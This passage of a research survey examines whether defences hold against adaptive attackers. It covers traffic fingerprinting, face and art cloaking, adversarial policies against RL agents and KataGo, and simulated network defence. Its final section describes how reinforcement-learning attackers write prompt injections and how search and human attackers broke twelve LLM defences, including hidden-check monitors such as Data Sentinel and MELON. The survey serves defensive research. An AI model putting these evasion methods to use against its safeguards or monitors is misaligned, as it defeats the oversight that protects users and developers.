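Fine-tuning was the most effective of the four countermeasures, raising accuracy to between 21% and 28%. A trigger redesigned to resemble the target page's normal traffic brought accuracy back down to about 10%. Fine-tuning on undisguised traffic can remove the false association from a model, but it can't train the model to identify pages from disguised traffic. It is therefore a weak substitute for training on correctly labelled, disguised recordings of every page, which none of the four countermeasures did.

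The result for FRONT gives a rough idea of what such an attacker might achieve. FRONT adds a similar number of dummy packets but no trap, and RF identified 97% of visits after training on traffic defended by it. RF's accuracy against TrapFlow could be lower, because TrapFlow's packets come in larger bursts, which may hide more. An attacker could also notice the trap without knowing which sites people had visited, because its classifier would label nearly every visit as the same page.

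All of TrapFlow's results come from its designers, so an outside test with correctly labelled disguised traffic would be the most useful next experiment. Until then, the 6% is evidence only of how well TrapFlow works against an attacker it has misled. Tamaraw sends traffic on a regular schedule, so it doesn't depend on misleading the attacker. In the same tests it held RF's accuracy to 9.6%, but it increased the data sent by 143% and page load times by 28%. *Lightening the Load* (2025) reduces this overhead by grouping similar pages and adjusting the schedule to the group as the page loads. It keeps a proven limit on the attacker's accuracy, and the current attacks it tested stayed within that limit.

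## What if the defence cannot be changed after release?

Tor's developers can change how they disguise traffic if an eavesdropper learns to recognise the disguised traffic. People who publish photographs can't change the copies that others have already downloaded. They can try to protect a picture by *cloaking* it before they post it. A cloaking tool makes small changes to the picture, ideally too small for viewers to notice, in the hope of spoiling any model trained on it. The attacker is whoever trains the model, such as a company building a face recogniser or a forger who fine-tunes an image generator to copy an artist's style.

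Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) cloak faces by changing each photo a person posts until one or more existing recognisers, called *surrogates*, no longer place it near the person's real face. The cloaked photos act as adversarial examples in the training data. A recogniser that learns from them should associate the person's name with features that the real face lacks. The photo it later has to identify, perhaps from a security camera, is unaltered. The designers don't know which recogniser an attacker will use, so they hope that changes that fool the surrogates will also fool others.

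### Why a new cloak can't replace an old one

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that cloaking cannot protect people's privacy. The attacker here is the model's trainer, though the paper calls the trainer the defender and the user the attacker. It compares two games. In the *static game*, the user cloaks some photos, the attacker trains a recogniser on them, and the game ends with a test on an unaltered photo. The user wins if the changes were small and the recogniser names the wrong person. The *dynamic game* has many rounds. The user posts new photos in each, and both sides may change their methods, but the attacker keeps every photo from earlier rounds.

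An attacker who keeps old photos has a decisive advantage, because the user cannot change the cloaks on photos the attacker already holds. Suppose that in round 10 of the arms race the attacker finds a training method that resists the cloak from round 3. The attacker can then train on the photos from round 3 and ignore all the later ones, however good their cloaks are. The old photos remain useful because faces change slowly. A recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30.

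The user is the leader in a Stackelberg game in which some of the follower's moves don't exist yet. If A(t) is the set of training methods known at time t, the attacker's best success against a cloak d is

max over a in A(t) of L(d, a)

The set only grows, so this maximum can never fall. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone discovers a method that resists a given cloak. The cloak then has a 33% chance of lasting five years (0.8⁵). If half of a user's photos carry one cloak and half carry another, and the two fail independently, the chance that both last five years is only 11% (0.8¹⁰). The attacker needs to defeat only one of them, so an improved version of the tool doesn't repair the damage when the old version fails.

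The user also knows less than the attacker. The tool must be public so that ordinary people can use it, but the attacker can keep its recogniser private, so users may never find out whether their cloaks worked. The advantage reverses when people alter their appearance in front of the camera, because the attacker then has to commit to a recogniser first and the person can adapt to it.

### Retraining on cloaked faces, or waiting

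Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey on FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They ran each experiment 20 times, each time choosing a different celebrity as the user and cloaking all of that person's training photos but no one else's. The recogniser turned each photo into a list of numbers and gave a new photo the name of the training photo with the closest numbers. With WebFace, a standard recogniser, the error rate was 8% for unprotected people and between 55% and 77% for cloaked ones, depending on the tool.

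An *adaptive* attacker retrains on cloaked examples. The researchers ran photos of 265 other celebrities through the public tools and fine-tuned WebFace to identify each person from both cloaked and uncloaked photos. The error rate for protected users was then no higher than for the average user, so cloaking gave them essentially no protection. Retraining against a published cloak is easier than adversarial training because the cloak stays the same, while in adversarial training the attack changes whenever the model does. Such retraining may even happen by accident when people have both cloaked and uncloaked photos online.

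The attacker can also look for cloaks. A detector trained on photos of 25 people found 99.8% of the cloaked photos of 20 others, with almost no false alarms. The attacker could use it to discard the cloaked photos. If even one uncloaked photo remained, the protection was greatly weakened.

An *oblivious* attacker knows nothing about cloaks and switches to a better recogniser when one appears. The first version of Fawkes seriously affected only WebFace, which its designers had used as the surrogate. Version 1.0, from April 2021, raised the error rate to 100% on its own surrogate and fooled several other recognisers, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but did much worse against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, a general-purpose image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. That recogniser's error rate was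 16%, compared with about 8% without cloaks.

Updating the Fawkes cloak didn't help people who had already used the old one. When half of a user's photos had the first version's cloak and half had version 1.0's, the error rate on version 1.0's surrogate fell from 100% to 6%.

The researchers saw the same decline with pictures of everyday objects. They altered images so that the correct label was never among the top five guesses of a group of networks from around 2015. A slightly newer network, from December 2015, had the correct label in its top five 36% of the time, and one from 2020 did 86% of the time. Neither had been trained on these alterations. A cloak's designer therefore has to assume both that attackers won't retrain on cloaked photos and that recognisers in general won't improve much.

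All of these tests used tidy datasets with one protected person at a time, which probably made the attacker's task easier. But they counted only the recogniser's first guess, while police looking for a suspect might accept a list of 50 candidates.

### Copying an artist's style

Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth try to stop forgers from fine-tuning an image generator on an artist's work. Generators such as Stable Diffusion compress a picture into a shorter code, remove noise from the code in steps, and expand the result into an image. Glaze and Mist alter the artwork so that its code corresponds to a different style. Anti-DreamBooth, built to prevent fake pictures of real people, instead interferes with the noise-removal stage.

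Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested all three on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 cloaked pictures by each artist, generated images for ten prompts, and compared them with images from a generator fine-tuned on the same artist's uncloaked work. For each pair, five online workers chose the image that looked better or matched the artist's style more closely. The workers should choose the image from the generator trained on cloaked art 50% of the time if the cloak had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

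The forger got much of the way to 50% against Glaze without trying to defeat it. When the forger used a standard fine-tuning script, the workers preferred the forgery from cloaked art 30% of the time, while Glaze's original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%. The two studies' scripts differed mainly in software library, model and settings. An artist cannot control any of these, so a cloak that depends on them gives little protection.

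The researchers then tried four ways of weakening the cloaks. Three cleaned the pictures before fine-tuning, using random noise, publicly available image models or both. The fourth was more elaborate but didn't work noticeably better. The best method had a median success rate above 40% against each tool. Most of the techniques existed before the tools came out, so forgers could have used them from the start.

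For most artists, picking the best of the four results for each prompt made the forgeries about as popular as images from uncloaked art. However, this gives the forger four tries against one image from uncloaked art. With no cloak, the best of four equally good attempts should win about 80% of the time, so the cloaks may still have had some effect. The single-method figure of just over 40% is a fairer measure.

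Glaze's developers had criticised an earlier attack, IMPRESS, for relying on automated scores in its evaluation and for working poorly on artists the generator didn't already know. Hönig and colleagues therefore used human judges, and their best method worked about equally well on contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%). Most of the judges were not artists, because few artists wanted to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. The researchers reply that ordinary buyers' opinions matter too, because buyers who accept a forgery may stop buying from the artist.

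Version 2.0 of both Glaze and Mist came out after the user study, and neither stopped the attacks. Glaze 2.1 was then designed to counter these attacks. It may protect new work until someone finds another attack, but it can't protect pictures that forgers have already saved.

### Raising the cost of scraping

Nightshade, from the team behind Glaze, has a different aim. It alters pictures so that a generator trained on them produces the wrong thing for a particular prompt. *Nightshade* (2023) gives the example of Disney applying it to pictures of Cinderella. The tool is meant to deter companies from ignoring requests not to scrape. The paper argues that a few altered pictures can do harm, and that filtering them out would mean checking millions or billions of images. Even a perfect filter would serve the owner's purpose, because it would keep the pictures out of the company's training data.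 By June 2025 Glaze and Nightshade together had almost nine million downloads, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*.

The last part of that argument is the strongest, but it assumes that a company that detects an alteration can't also remove it. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a tool that does both. They ran pictures through the public protection tools and trained a network on the results. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the network estimates the alteration, δ, in a picture x. If the estimate's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are, exceeds a threshold, LightShed classes the picture as protected and subtracts the estimate, leaving x − δ. It detected 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade, with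 no false alarms.

Checking billions of pictures would still take some computing, but one pass through a small network would add little to the processing a scraper already does to train on them. For a forger with 18 pictures, the extra computing is negligible. The added computing is therefore a better argument for deterring large companies than for protecting an individual artist from a determined imitator.

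LightShed's ability to remove cloaks is less certain than its ability to detect them. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used LightShed on cat pictures cloaked with Mist, fine-tuned a generator on the results, and showed its output to 15 people. In over 85% of comparisons, people preferred images from a generator trained on uncloaked pictures. The researchers conclude that LightShed failed to remove Mist. But people did not reliably prefer those images to ones from a generator trained on pictures with Mist left in place, so LightShed may instead have damaged the pictures.

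Pleimling and colleagues had more success with general image models. They gave each model a protected picture and a short instruction to remove noise, with no information about the protection. This worked to some degree on all six protections they tried. One was UnGANable, which alters photos of faces so that a deepfake generator can't reproduce them. Without cleaning, none of the generator's faces matched the real person. Cleaning with the oldest of the four open models raised the match rate to 63%, although simple blurring did equally well, and cleaning with the best of the four raised it to 78%.

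In these results, an oblivious attacker who waited for a newer model did better than an adaptive one who retrained an older model. When the researchers fine-tuned one of the models on pairs of protected and unprotected faces, its success rose from 64% to 70%. A newer model without any such training reached 78%.

### Attempts to build a stronger cloak

A designer who knows how attackers remove cloaks can try to plan for it. Pleimling and colleagues put one of their image models inside UnGANable's design process, so that each adjustment to the cloak took the cleaning into account. Only about one in six of the new cloaks survived cleaning by the same model. A similar redesign of SIREN, which hides a mark in pictures to reveal whether a generator has trained on them, did not survive at all. LightShed works because existing alterations follow regular patterns, so *Interpreting Structured Perturbations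 in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* explores alterations that are more random and vary more across the picture.

Another proposal is to give every user a secret. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that if each cloak depended on random numbers known only to its user, an attacker that trained on other people's cloaks might learn nothing useful about that user's cloak. They call designing such a cloak an open problem. The success of the Dolos traffic defence, which uses a secret in this way, suggests that the idea might work.

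Photographs, however, are a harder case than traffic. *BridgePure* (2024) describes an attacker that submits a small set of its own pictures to a protection service and uses the before-and-after pairs to learn how to clean other people's. Individual secrets might prevent this, unless the attacker obtained both versions of some of the user's own photos. But as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out, they would do nothing against the oblivious attacker, because it doesn't learn from cloaked examples.

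### Data that provably resists learning

A cloak has to leave the person in the photo recognisable to friends, so the identifying information is still there, and a future model that recognises faces as people do could use it. Removing that information by blurring or replacing the face would protect against all future models, but it would also make the photo useless to friends.

Some researchers have nevertheless looked for guarantees. They work on *unlearnable examples*, pictures altered so that a classifier trained on them does badly on ordinary pictures. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, offer a limit on that classifier's accuracy. They train a classifier on the altered pictures, make 1,000 copies with random noise of size σ added to the weights, and test each copy on ordinary pictures. The limit holds with probability at least q for a classifier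 drawn at random from this cloud of copies, even if the centre of the cloud moves by a distance of up to η. To allow for the move, they take the accuracy at the quantile

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1, this is roughly the 99.4th percentile of the copies' scores. On CIFAR-10, where guessing is right 10% of the time, the limit was 13.7%.

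This guarantee is limited because attackers search for weights that work well rather than drawing them at random, and a rare good set can lie inside the cloud without violating it. Wang, Xue and colleagues took a classifier that had trained on their altered pictures in the usual way and fine-tuned it on a fifth of the unaltered training set. Its accuracy rose from 12% to 72%, and most of the gain required moving the weights a distance of no more than 1. A new classifier would have learned a good deal from the unaltered pictures alone, so the experiment mainly shows that an attacker with some clean data can easily repair the damage.

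Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to raise the *Bayes error*, the error rate of the best possible classifier. They alter each picture slightly so that pictures from different classes look more alike to an existing network. They prove that, with small enough steps, their estimate of the Bayes error never ends up lower than it started. The theorem doesn't guarantee any particular rise in the error. It also concerns the altered pictures, while the attacker wants to classify ordinary ones, so it sets no limit on the attacker's accuracy.

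Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are more informative:

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|
| All unaltered | 95.1% |
| All altered, standard training | 28.1% |
| All altered, adversarial training | 74.5% |
| Half unaltered, half altered by an older method | 92.5% |
| Half unaltered, half altered by the new method | 69.7% |
| The unaltered half alone | 91.2% |

Adversarial training recovered 69% of the lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues consider 74.5% accuracy too low for the classifier to be useful in practice, but they acknowledge that defenders can't change the pictures after release, so a better training method could raise the figure later.

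The new method harms the attacker's model more than the older one does when the attacker trains on a mix of altered and unaltered pictures. But an attacker that can tell them apart, as the detector for Fawkes and LowKey could, would discard the altered half and reach 91.2% accuracy. This would help a person whose online photos are all altered, because the attacker would have no pictures of them left to train on. It wouldn't help anyone who still has a few old, unaltered photos online.

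## Do trained agents withstand newly trained opponents?

People can't change a cloaked photograph after posting it, and developers often choose to leave a trained agent unchanged too. In safety-critical systems, they usually test an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. An attacker who can play against the frozen agent can keep practising until an attack works.

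In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can need little training to beat a trained agent. An *adversarial policy* beats one particular victim by exploiting its weaknesses, without necessarily being good at the game. The attacker controls only another player in the same environment and can't alter the victim's weights or sensor readings. When the victim is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, as in McMahan and colleagues' model.

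The victims were simulated robots that had trained by *self-play*, meaning against other learning agents and their older versions, for at least 680 million time steps. The adversary trained for 20 million, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversary played the blocker and never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

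Two checks suggest that the adversary won by confusing the runner. When the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed value, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary but played worse against a normal blocker. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

Gleave and colleagues then fine-tuned the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But new adversaries trained against the fine-tuned runner won at least as often as the first one had before the fine-tuning. They won differently, by lying where the runner would trip over them, so the defence may have removed the original confusion.

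### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially skilled, but a highly skilled agent has also proved exploitable. KataGo, an open-source program, plays the board game Go far better than any human. An earlier team trained an adversary that beat its 2022 version in 97% of games, with a strategy that loses to human amateurs. In this strategy, known as the *cyclic attack*, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger and loses the whole ring.

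*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. These adversaries can run KataGo's neural network on any position but can't see its weights.

The results depend on how far KataGo looks ahead. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search explores those moves and the replies to them. Each *visit* is one pass through this tree, which typically adds one new position. More visits make KataGo slower but stronger. It is already superhuman at 64 visits per move, and the adversaries always used 600.

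The first defence was *positional adversarial training*, which KataGo's developer began in December 2022. A small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, started from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that adversary against it, which produced a slight variant of the old attack and restored the win rate to 92%, using 8% of the computing used for the defence.

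Another adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The developer added examples of this "gift attack" and of a newer cyclic attack to the training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary that beat the retrained version.

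The second defence, *iterated adversarial training*, ran for nine rounds. In each round, the victim trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved victim. After the ninth round, the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, having used 26% as much computing as the victim. A separate adversary that had never played against the intermediate victims won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the victim's computing.

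| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (2022) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| No defence (2022) | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| Positional training (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Positional training (May 2024) | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| Positional training (May 2024) | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last of the nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
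| Nine rounds | Last of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |

The compute percentages make these attacks look several times smaller, relative to the defence, than they were, because the victim's total includes KataGo's original training. The separate adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, about a fifth of what the nine rounds added to that total. The last of the nine adversaries took 7,337 GPU-days, counting the earlier adversaries it started from, or about a tenth more than the nine rounds added.

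### Why old attacks failed and new ones worked

The final victim beat all the earlier adversaries because its training data still included games from every round. But it seems to have learned to recognise particular attacks rather than the principle behind them, so the attacker only had to find a variation it hadn't practised against. All nine adversaries used a ring, and varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human, since the right response is always to capture the inner group before the ring is captured, which amateurs can do virtually every time.

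Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the victim to resist them, so defending against any one fixed attack takes comparatively little. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the remaining variations, but generating them would have to take much less computing. They also suggest updating the victim during play, while attackers are still learning to exploit it.

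The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it without retraining, and a fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness probably comes from self-play or from deep learning more generally, though a much larger transformer might avoid it.

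The defences did stop the attacks they had trained on, and nine rounds of training made it harder to extend new attacks to a victim that searches deeply. The separate adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and its progress had levelled off, whereas the original adversary had moved quickly from beating a shallow search to beating a deep one. A defender who could run eight times as much search would be nearly safe from the separate adversary, though not from the last adversary of the nine rounds. The training also made the victim weaker at ordinary Go, where it lost 66% of games to the 2022 version it had started from.

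### Training towards an equilibrium

Repeated rounds of attack and defence may never settle. In the earlier example, a guard who always responds to the intruder's latest choice keeps switching between routes A and B and never reaches the random mix that would limit the intruder to 64%. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that iterated training can fail to converge even in simple games. Its method instead aims directly for a saddle point, where the attacker gains nothing by retraining.

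PATROL trains several policies for each side, two in the main experiments. In each round, it trains every policy against the opposing policy that reduces its reward the most. At the end, all the policies play each other, and PATROL keeps the strongest on each side. Guo and colleagues prove that the result approaches a saddle point, which means that if the victim earns V against PATROL's own opposing policy, no other opponent can reduce its expected reward below V − ε. The error ε comes from estimating the value of positions and shrinks with more training games.

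The minimum this guarantees may be low. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's policy for one side beat its policy for the other in 76% of games, so the weaker side can't count on winning more than about 24%. The proof also concerns what happens eventually, and doesn't show that a particular policy has trained for long enough. It covers only two-player zero-sum games in which both players move at once, which excludes turn-based games such as Go and poker.

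Guo and colleagues tested PATROL by training new adversaries against it in four robot contests, Pong and the strategy game StarCraft II. They used Gleave and colleagues' method and a stronger one that also rewards the adversary for changing the victim's behaviour. On average, no new adversary beat a PATROL policy more often than PATROL's own opposing policy did. This is the expected result at a saddle point, but a better attack might still find a weakness.

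Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, train both sides together but let the attacker learn much faster, which is called *timescale separation*. The attacker is close to its best response by the time the victim takes its next small step, so each step improves the victim's worst case rather than its performance against an attacker that is about to change. This follows the order of a Stackelberg game, with the victim as leader.

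They prove that the victim's worst-case loss, averaged over the training run, comes within any chosen margin δ of the lowest possible. The victim's step size is proportional to δ⁸ and the attacker's to δ⁴, so for δ = 0.1 the attacker's steps are about 10,000 times larger, ignoring constants. The number of steps needed grows polynomially with 1/δ and with the number of states and actions. This is stronger than proving eventual convergence, but the proof assumes each policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no one could write down such a table, and the proof doesn't cover the neural networks that people use instead.

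Timescale separation also worked well in experiments that the proof doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to control simulated sumo wrestlers, then trained new attackers against the finished victims. The attackers did worse against victims trained with timescale separation than against those trained by self-play or with both sides learning at the same speed.

### When more attackers join the game

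A guarantee for two players does not cover a third. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked victims with agents that belong to neither side and never fight, but affect the victim through the shared environment. On a StarCraft II map with one soldier on each side, the victim won every game without the attack and 4% of games with it. A victim trained with PATROL won 82% under attack. When the researchers changed the number of adversarial agents and retrained them, that victim's win rate fell to 38%.

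This doesn't contradict PATROL's theorem, because changing the number of agents creates a different game. Peng and colleagues note that PATROL was designed for two agents with opposed goals. They also changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from retraining alone. Still, the result shows a practical problem for agents in open settings such as public roads, where the defender can't fix the number of other participants in advance.

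In a harder StarCraft II task, ordinary retraining raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

### Simulated network defence

The same problem arises when the trained agent defends a computer network. CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition, simulates a company network with 13 machines. The attacker starts on an employee's computer and tries to reach and disrupt an operational server. The defender can inspect machines, remove malicious software, set up decoys, or restore a machine to a clean state, which interrupts its users. Competitors trained their defenders against two scripted attackers, one that took a direct path to the server and one that took over each part of the network before moving on.

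Defenders trained this way can depend on small details of the scripts. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, changed the second script so that the attacker sometimes attacked machines it already controlled. Simple untrained defenders did better against this less efficient attacker, but five of the six trained defenders did worse, with penalties 11% to 65% higher. This was probably because the new attacker also returned to machines it had lost, which the original never did.

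*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) trained attackers against two strong defenders. CardiffUni, the competition winner, has a separate policy for each scripted attacker and chooses between them. KEEP uses a network designed to handle different network layouts. Some of the attackers also had new abilities: flooding machines with traffic, and using a stealthy exploit that the defender detects 10% of the time instead of 95%.

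They measured success as the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the server. One group of attackers learned from the competition's own scoring. Another earned rewards for each stage of an attack, such as moving from the employees' machines to the company's servers. The last column gives the better of two versions of the second kind:

| Defender | Attacker's new abilities | Scripted attackers | Learned, competition scoring | Learned, staged rewards |
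|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | None | 0% | 3% | 66% |
| CardiffUni | Flooding | 0% | 4% | 61% |
| CardiffUni | Stealth | 0% | 7% | 72% |
| CardiffUni | Both | 0% | 24% | 73% |
| KEEP | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KEEP | Flooding | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| KEEP | Stealth | 0% | 14% | 73% |
| KEEP | Both | 0% | 15% | 63% |

Both defenders look perfect against the scripted attackers. CardiffUni fails against a learned attacker even without new abilities, while KEEP fails only when the attacker can do something KEEP never saw in training. The choice of reward also matters a great deal, since a tester who trained attackers only on the competition's scoring would have measured CardiffUni's weakness in the original game as 3% instead of 66%. So KEEP's 0% in that game might mean that its defence is good or that nobody has yet trained a strong enough attacker.

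Potteiger and colleagues then trained KEEP against a mix of the learned and scripted attackers. The learned attackers' success rate fell to 8% when they had only the stealthy exploit and to zero in the other cases. When the attackers had both new abilities, KEEP's average penalty against them fell from 894 to 40. Its penalty against the direct scripted attacker rose by much less, from 15 to 21.

KEEP achieved these results against the attackers it had just trained on. Potteiger and colleagues didn't train new attackers against the adapted defender, so its success is comparable to that of Gleave and colleagues' fine-tuned runner, or KataGo after positional training, before anyone trained a new adversary against them.

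## Do language-model defences withstand attackers trained against them?

A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a language model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a weapon. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an outsider hides in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. Both are hard to prevent because the developer's rules, the user's message and any outside text reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, and the model can tell which parts are instructions only from the text itself (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*).

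### How a model learns to write attacks

The attacker's position is similar to that of the Go adversaries. The victim stays fixed, and the attacker can keep trying and earns a reward when it wins. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, train a small language model to write prompt injections with the following loop:

1. The attacking model receives a task, such as answering a question about a document, and a goal that the attacker wants the victim to carry out instead. It writes a group of candidate texts.
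2. The researchers insert each text into the document, and the defended model responds.
3. A grader gives each text a reward *r* of 1 if the response achieves the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO changes the attacking model's weights, so that texts with above-average rewards become more likely.

In step 4, each text counts in proportion to (r − r̄)/σ, where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If every text in a group fails, this value is zero for all of them and the attacker learns nothing from that group. If each text has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past a strong defence, 98.4% of groups of 16 contain no success.

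Yin and colleagues found that the rare successes can also hinder training, because the attacker repeats whatever worked and stops exploring before it finds anything that works more widely. Against one model fine-tuned to ignore injections, the average reward under standard GRPO stayed near zero. It rose steadily after they added a bonus for varied output when successes are rare and gave those successes extra weight. A tester who had stopped at standard GRPO could easily have mistaken a failure of training for a strong defence. The improved attacker trained on only 100 examples from one dataset, yet across 13 benchmarks none of the eight defences both resisted it and left the model useful for ordinary work.

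The attacker has to find out whether each attempt worked. *Learning to Inject* (2026) points out that this is possible wherever the attacker can detect the injected action, such as when an email arrives. Its attacker also earns a reward when the victim completes the user's original task, which an outsider would rarely know. An attacker who runs a private copy of the defended system gets both signals, and the real defender never sees the failed attempts.

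### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences of four kinds. Some add text to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs with a separate detector, and some rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The researchers had four families of attack (gradients, reinforcement learning, search and people) and chose the ones they thought most likely to work on each defence.

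The attacking model was trained with weight updates against four of the defences. In each session it made five attempts at a task, seeing the response and a score after each, and the updates drew on 32 sessions per task. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective passage to the prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful requests. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. The attacker did badly at the start of training and much better after a few rounds, so the updates seem to have helped. However, a gradient attack did almost as well against RPO, succeeding 96% of the time.

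Automated search and human attackers broke the other eight defences. The table compares a fixed attack with a search of up to 800 queries on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an agent with tools such as email reads material containing planted instructions. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Kind | Model | Fixed attack | Search | Ordinary tasks |
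|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Secret check | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| None | | Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 57% |
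| MetaSecAlign | Training | Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% | 73% |

Here it makes more sense to compare the same search with and without the defence than to measure recovery. Recovery for MELON would be almost 300%, because search is also much better than the fixed attack when there is no defence. MELON lowers the search's success rate by 11 percentage points and PIGuard lowers it by 29, but PIGuard also cuts the number of ordinary tasks completed by almost half.

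Spotlighting did better on GPT-5 Mini, where it lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47% without reducing performance on ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger search would eliminate this difference.

In the human competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, each challenge was beaten by at least one participant. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This doesn't mean that a typical participant was better than the search, because the participants had many independent tries between them while the search ran once per scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

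Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems decide which tools to use before reading any untrusted text, so the text can't change the plan. This restricts what any attacker can achieve, whatever it has learned, but it also prevents the agent from doing tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

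### What are hidden checks worth?

Data Sentinel is one of the two defences that rely on a secret check the attacker can't see. It gives a second model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the system rejects the text, which has presumably hijacked the model. The designers reported that Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker that could try repeatedly. It got past the check every time and made the main model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

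A fresh key for every message would not have helped, because the attacker didn't need the key. It only needed text that changed the main task and left the second model able to repeat the key. However, the attacker's score included how likely the second model was to produce the key, a probability that an outsider wouldn't normally see. Its scores were uniformly low for the first part of training, until it found a few texts that partly worked and rapidly improved on them.

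MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the instructions must have come from the outside text, so MELON raises an alarm. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search for attacks that was given no information about this design succeeded in 76% of scenarios, because it came across texts that took effect only in the normal run. When the search was given the full design, it quickly found a method for writing such texts and succeeded in 95%.

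MELON stopped the search in 24% of scenarios when its design was hidden and in only 5% when the attacker knew it, so secrecy accounted for most of its remaining protection. That 19-point difference is much smaller than the effect of letting the attacker try repeatedly, which raised success from 23% with the fixed attack to 76% even with the design hidden. MELON's design is public, so by Kerckhoffs's principle the 5% figure is the one to plan around. Participants in the competition, who didn't know which defences they might be facing, still produced 69 successful injections against MELON.

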